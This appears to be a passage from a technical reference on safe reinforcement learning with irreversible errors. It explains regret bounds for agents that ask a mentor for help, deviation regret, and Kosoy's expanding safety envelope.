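In each of $T$ rounds, the agent observes an input $s_t$ and either chooses an action $a_t$ or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t(s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened so far. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of getting through all $T$ rounds. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

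$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t).$$

A product punishes errors that hardly change a sum:

| Payoffs over 1,000 rounds | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in every round | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0.999 in every round | 999 | 0.368 |
| 0.99 in 100 rounds, 1 in the others | 999 | 0.366 |
| 0 in one round, 1 in the others | 999 | 0 |

Sublinear regret in the usual sense is of no use here. Suppose each payoff over $T$ rounds falls short of 1 by $1/\sqrt{T}$. The average shortfall tends to zero as $T$ grows, but the chance of survival is about $2 \times 10^{-44}$ for 10,000 rounds and below $10^{-434}$ for a million. For the chance of survival to approach 1, the *total* shortfall has to tend to zero, which Plaut and colleagues call *subconstant* regret. With a total shortfall of $T^{-1/4}$, the agent has a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds and a 97% chance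 of surviving a million.

The agent knows $T$ in advance and is more careful from the first round if $T$ is large, so a longer run can be safer even though every extra round can only add risk.

The agent never observes its payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. How much a small regret guarantees depends on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a 0.1% risk per round has a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000 rounds, so every agent's regret is below 0.005%. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application.

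### An agent that asks too rarely

An agent that asks questions in a vanishing share of rounds can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm's number of questions is sublinear in $T$, its worst-case expected regret tends to 1, the highest possible value. This holds even if the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows all of them in advance.

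The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout. The other is safe at the section's ends but slightly risky in between, with the greatest risk at the midpoint. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

With a million rounds, 1,000 questions, 31,623 sections and a slope of 1 for the risk, at least 97% of the sections never contain a question, and the agent can only guess in those. A wrong guess has an average risk of 0.0008%, but the agent makes about 484,000 of them, so its chance of survival is roughly 2%. That chance falls to about $10^{-54}$ with $10^{12}$ rounds, a million questions and a billion sections. The mentor is certain to survive in both cases.

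The number of sections must lie between the number of questions and the number of rounds. With as many sections as rounds, the risk per error is so small that even an agent that is wrong every time has at least a 60% chance of surviving.

### When a few questions are enough

The construction works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a class $\Pi$ of policies that contains the mentor's, and that this class is learnable in the ordinary theory of online learning, where no mistake is fatal. With two actions, either of two conditions is enough:

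- $\Pi$ has finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in $\Pi$ is always right.
- $\Pi$ has finite *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs on which the policies in $\Pi$ produce every possible combination of actions, and the inputs are *$\sigma$-smooth*. Smoothness means that no set of inputs is ever more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as under some fixed distribution.

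Policies of the form "act if the reading is above $c$" have VC dimension 1, because no such policy acts on a lower reading and refrains on a higher one. But their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can keep forcing mistakes by picking readings in the middle of the range where $c$ might still lie. Smoothness prevents this by limiting how precisely the adversary can choose readings. Plaut and colleagues show that even without smoothness, finite VC dimension is enough for some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, but they leave open whether it is enough for all classes. Problems with more than two actions reduce to yes-or-no predictions, one for each action.

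They also need an assumption about danger, which they call *local generalization*. There is a constant $L$ such that for all inputs $s$ and $s'$,

$$\big|\mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert.$$

So if the agent uses in $s$ the action it saw the mentor take in $s'$, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action in $s$ by at most $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. The bound allows fatal actions. But if an action is certainly fatal in $s$ and the mentor's own action there is safe, the mentor cannot take the fatal action in any input closer than $1/L$ to $s$. Where the mentor switches from one action to another, both must be almost equally safe.

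Whether the assumption holds depends on how the inputs are encoded. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a suitable encoding would have to place these two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know the encoding or $L$, but it must be able to compute the distance from the current input to the nearest relevant input it has asked about.

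Neither assumption is enough alone. The sections in the lower bound satisfy local generalization, so that assumption by itself does not rule the bound out. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid even one wrong prediction, which is too much to expect even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

### How the agent decides when to ask

In their sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues give a concrete version of the algorithm for two actions. The agent keeps a finite set of policies that approximates $\Pi$ and gives each one a weight. In every round it does the following:

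1. It predicts the mentor's action at random, choosing each action with a probability equal to the total weight of the policies that recommend it.
2. It checks its records for an input within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one in which the mentor took the predicted action. If there is none, it asks, copies the mentor and records the answer.
3. If there is one, it takes the predicted action.
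4. With probability $k/T$, it uses the mentor's answer for training, asking if it has not already done so, and divides by $e$ (about 2.7) the weight of every policy that disagrees with this answer.

The training questions make wrong predictions rare. The check in step 2 ensures that the mentor has taken the same action nearby, so each wrong prediction adds at most $L\varepsilon$ to the risk. In the heaven-and-hell problem, the agent has no records at the first step, so it asks the mentor and goes where the mentor would go.

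For inputs in $n$ dimensions, the agent uses $k = T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ and $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(n+1)}$. Suppose there is one dimension, there are a million rounds ($T = 10^6$), inputs are uniformly distributed, and $L$, the VC dimension and all constants equal 1. The agent then asks roughly 31,600 training questions and at most a few thousand others. It makes about 360 errors, each with an added risk of at most 0.001, so the total added risk is at most about 0.36. With $10^{12}$ rounds, it makes about 22,000 errors, but the limit on the added risk of each falls to one in a million, so the total is at most about 0.022. The share of rounds in which it asks a question also falls, from over 3% to 0.1%.

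The original paper balanced regret and the number of questions differently. Its total regret shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and its number of questions grows like $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, again ignoring constants and logarithms. For one dimension and a million rounds, this gives a regret of 0.01 with 100,000 questions, compared with 0.03 and 31,600 under the newer settings.

### From avoiding catastrophe to high reward

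An agent can avoid every catastrophe and still earn nothing. The sequel therefore considers Markov decision processes in which some states may be unreachable from others and nobody resets the agent. The state space can be infinite, since an agent in the real world will probably never see exactly the same state twice. If $s^m_1, s^m_2, \dots$ are the states the mentor would pass through when run from the same starting distribution, the regret is

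$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s^m_t, \pi^m(s^m_t)) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

This regret compares the agent with the mentor, each following its own trajectory. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent to hell, the agent's regret grows by 1 at every later step. In this respect the measure is as strict as the regret defined at the start of this reference, which compares the agent with the optimal policy. The two measures coincide only if the mentor is optimal.

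Plaut and colleagues split this regret by adding and subtracting the reward for taking the mentor's actions in the *agent's* states. *Action-based regret* is what the agent loses by acting differently from the mentor in the states it visits, and *state-based regret* is what it loses by being in worse states. If an agent goes through a one-way door into a poorer room and from then on does what the mentor would do there, it incurs no further action-based regret, but its state-based regret keeps growing.

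The guarantee on catastrophes limits both parts. Because the agent never sees its payoffs, its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. After fixing the agent's behaviour, the proof can therefore choose any set of states and any later step, and define an action's payoff as the probability of being in that set at that step if the mentor takes over immediately after the action. The total shortfall in this payoff limits how much less likely the agent is than the mentor to be in the set. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the agent's expected loss from worse states at any step is no larger than this total.

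The losses over all steps add up to a regret of at most $T+1$ times the sum of the per-round shortfalls. Each permanent error can lose up to $T$ units of reward, so the regret is sublinear only if this sum tends to zero.

The resulting bounds on the regret and on the number of questions both grow like

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

up to logarithms and constants. The regret also scales with $L$, and the number of questions with the size of the region the agent visits. Both are sublinear, but only barely if the state has many dimensions:

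| Dimensions $n$ | Growth | Per step after a million steps | Steps until it falls to 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $T^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | $T^{5/6}$ | 0.10 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | $T^{11/12}$ | 0.32 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | $T^{21/22}$ | 0.53 | $10^{44}$ |

The table leaves out constants and logarithms, so the true figures are worse. The agent needs so many questions because it must cover an $n$-dimensional space with examples. Plaut and colleagues suggest that recorded demonstrations could replace many of these questions. They report that the exponent matches that of a 2012 bound by Ronald Ortner and Daniil Ryabko for infinite processes where every error is recoverable. Asking for help can therefore replace the assumption of recoverability without slowing the rate, although regret is then measured only against the mentor.

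Smoothness is also a strong condition in a decision process. If a transition leads to a state with certainty, that state must have a probability of at least $\sigma$ under the fixed distribution, so there can be at most $1/\sigma$ such states. A deterministic world with infinitely many reachable states is therefore never smooth, and the theorem then requires a finite Littlestone dimension.

### An agent that does not know its lifespan

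The settings of $k$ and $\varepsilon$ depend on $T$, so the agent must know $T$ in advance. Plaut and colleagues state that the standard doubling trick removes this requirement. The agent plans for one step, then two, then four, and so on, choosing new settings each time. The trick works for ordinary sublinear regret because the early periods contribute little to the total.

It does not seem to work for permanent errors. In one dimension, the bounds on the total shortfall in successive periods are 1, 0.84, 0.71, 0.59 and so on. These add up to about 6.3, but the proof requires a total that tends to zero. More generally, if an agent's first thousand steps together carry a 1% risk of a permanent loss of one unit per step, its regret is at least about $0.01T$ for every large $T$, however careful it becomes later. An agent without a known horizon can therefore have sublinear regret only if it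 takes no such risk.

A designer can still limit the total risk. If the first period lasts a million steps, the bounds in the example add up to about 0.2 over an unlimited lifetime. The average regret per step then stays below 0.2 but need not tend to zero.

The algorithm also has practical limits. The finite approximation of $\Pi$ takes a lot of computation. The check in step 2 amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. The model also assumes that the agent observes the full state.

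### Was it the first such guarantee?

The first version of the sequel claimed the first no-regret guarantee for general Markov decision processes. Kosoy's 2019 bound contradicts this claim. The abstract of Kosoy's paper, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that year (MIRI, 2019), describes a regret bound that assumes neither episodes nor a trap-free environment. The current version of the sequel claims priority only for infinite state spaces, but its conclusion still omits this restriction.

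| | Kosoy (2019) | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finitely many | Infinitely many allowed |
| What the agent knows | A finite list of hypotheses; the reward function | The mentor's policy class; distances between states |
| Mentor | Never lowers long-run value and sometimes acts optimally | Any fixed, deterministic policy in the class |
| Regret against | The optimal policy | The mentor |
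| Growth of regret | $T^{3/4}$, for a planning horizon of about $T$ steps | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

The narrower claim appears to be correct. Plaut and colleagues know of one other earlier result on reward, by Maillard and co-authors (2019), in which the agent requests trial runs from its current state. That result also assumes finitely many states. Its bound contains a parameter for how bad an irreversible action can be, and in the worst case both the regret and the number of trial runs grow linearly.

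Neither guarantee in the table implies the other. Suppose a mentor always stays in a room that gives a reward of 0.3 per step, although an open door leads to a room that gives 1. An agent that stays with the mentor has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure, but it gets 0.7 less reward per step than the optimal policy. Their agent doesn't use rewards, so it cannot discover that the other room is better. Kosoy's agent can outperform its mentor, but only if the mentor sometimes takes the best action, which this mentor never does.

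Plaut and colleagues also write that Kosoy's bound grows linearly with the number of states. In the form given in the previous section, the bound depends explicitly on the number of hypotheses, not the number of states. They argue more convincingly that a finite list of hypotheses is a strong assumption in a large world. But their own agent also starts with substantial knowledge, because the policy class and the distances determine which of the mentor's answers it can reuse.

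### Deviation regret

Other researchers have responded to permanent errors by changing how they measure performance. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues (2025) consider agents that never finish learning, in a world too complex for them to represent and where they can never return to an earlier state. They argue that a high average reward in such a world may only show that the agent reached a good region by luck. They propose instead to judge an agent by how well it adapts to the situations it gets into.

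A *deviation* $\varphi$ is a systematic change to the agent's policy, such as "always play this fixed policy instead". At each step, the measure compares what the agent would earn over the next $H$ steps with and without the deviation, starting from the history it has actually produced:

$$\rho_T(\varphi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, \varphi, h_{<t}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{t+H-1}\gamma^{i-t} r_i \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]\Big).$$

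The agent should bring this average to zero for every deviation in some chosen set. Dustin Morrill and co-authors introduced the measure in work on repeated games, and Elelimy and colleagues adapted it to a single history that can't be repeated.

An agent already in a trap has no deviation regret from then on. Suppose it takes the wrong first action in the heaven-and-hell problem, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and an unlimited $H$. Deviating to the right action would have earned 100 units of discounted reward at step 1. At every later step, both terms are 0. The deviation regret after a million steps is therefore 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001, whereas the ordinary regret is a million.

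This is close to weak asymptotic optimality, which also averages a gap in value along the agent's own history. When $H$ is unlimited, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent meets the new standard for any set of deviations, because no deviation can earn more than the optimal policy. Deviation regret is less demanding because it compares the agent only with the deviations in the set.

Elelimy and colleagues defend this with a two-state example. The agent starts in state 2, where staying gives a reward of 2 per step. Staying in state 1 gives 1, and switching in either direction gives $-10$. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1/2$, staying in state 2 forever is worth 4. An agent that explores will eventually reach state 1, where staying is worth 2 and going back is worth $-10 + 4/2 = -8$. They see no sense in comparing its future there with the one it could have had if it had never switched.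 If $\gamma$ is above 11/12, however, going back is better, and an agent that stays in state 1 has positive deviation regret.

They accept that their measure cannot rank agents. In another example, an agent must go left or right without any information. Left leads to endless games of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who always plays rock, and right leads to games of Go against a strong player. A poor learner that happens to go left earns more total reward than an excellent one that goes right. Deviation regret measures each agent only on the games it gets to play. This resembles Hutter's early proposal to count errors only on the agent's own history, and has the same drawback.

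One objection is that an agent can score well on the measure by reaching a place where nothing can be learned. Elelimy and colleagues reply that $H$ can slowly increase, so that any exit eventually becomes worth taking. This doesn't help if there is no exit, but they consider the agent to be doing the best it can if no deviation would improve matters.

Deviation regret can detect failures that are not traps. In a simulated swimming task without resets, agents trained with the standard algorithm PPO learned for a while but failed within 20 million steps in all ten runs. Earlier versions of the agents' networks would almost always have earned more reward from the same points, so the deviation regret was positive.

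To estimate the measure from a single run, Elelimy and colleagues assume that the agent takes every action with at least some fixed positive probability at every step. If one of those actions is fatal, the agent is certain to take it eventually.

### Counting the dangerous departures

Plaut and colleagues note that their model leaves out learning from errors that are bad but not catastrophic, as when someone becomes more careful about food after serious food poisoning. Kosoy has sketched an approach that accounts for such errors. The usual regret bounds depend on a single number for the whole process, such as its diameter, so the worst possible mistake determines the guarantee even if it can happen in only one place. Kosoy treats harmful but reversible mistakes as *quasi-traps*, which behave like traps over short periods. The guarantee would then depend on how common irreversible and nearly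 irreversible departures from the optimal trajectory are, without assuming ergodicity.

For example, suppose the optimal route passes through 500 states with two actions each. In three of these states, the wrong action leads to a pit that takes 10,000 steps to leave, and in the others it wastes one step. If the process is deterministic, an agent that tries each wrong action once loses about 30,500 units of reward. The UCRL2 bound, with a diameter of at least 10,000, is still vacuous after a billion steps. If the three pits had no exit, the diameter would be infinite, but the agent would need a warning or a mentor in only three states.

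Kosoy combines this idea with a method of safe exploration called the *expanding safety envelope*. Each hypothesis about the environment comes with a list of actions that are safe if that hypothesis is true, including an optimal action for every state. The agent tries only actions that are on every list. Their effects may rule out some hypotheses, so that more actions are known to be safe. The agent repeats this until it knows an optimal policy or can make no more progress.

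In the version of heaven and hell with a reliable letter, the opening step is safe under both hypotheses, and the letter then shows which action is safe next. In the original version, no first action is safe under both, so the method fails. Kosoy restricts the method this way because deciding whether an arbitrary prior with traps allows an agent to learn safely is NP-hard, whereas checking whether this particular procedure succeeds can be done efficiently.

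The resulting rule is to be optimistic about uncertainty that is easy to resolve and pessimistic about uncertainty that is hard to resolve. Kosoy only sketches this idea. She does not define the count of departures precisely or prove a regret bound from it, and she leaves open which bounds the safety envelope would allow.
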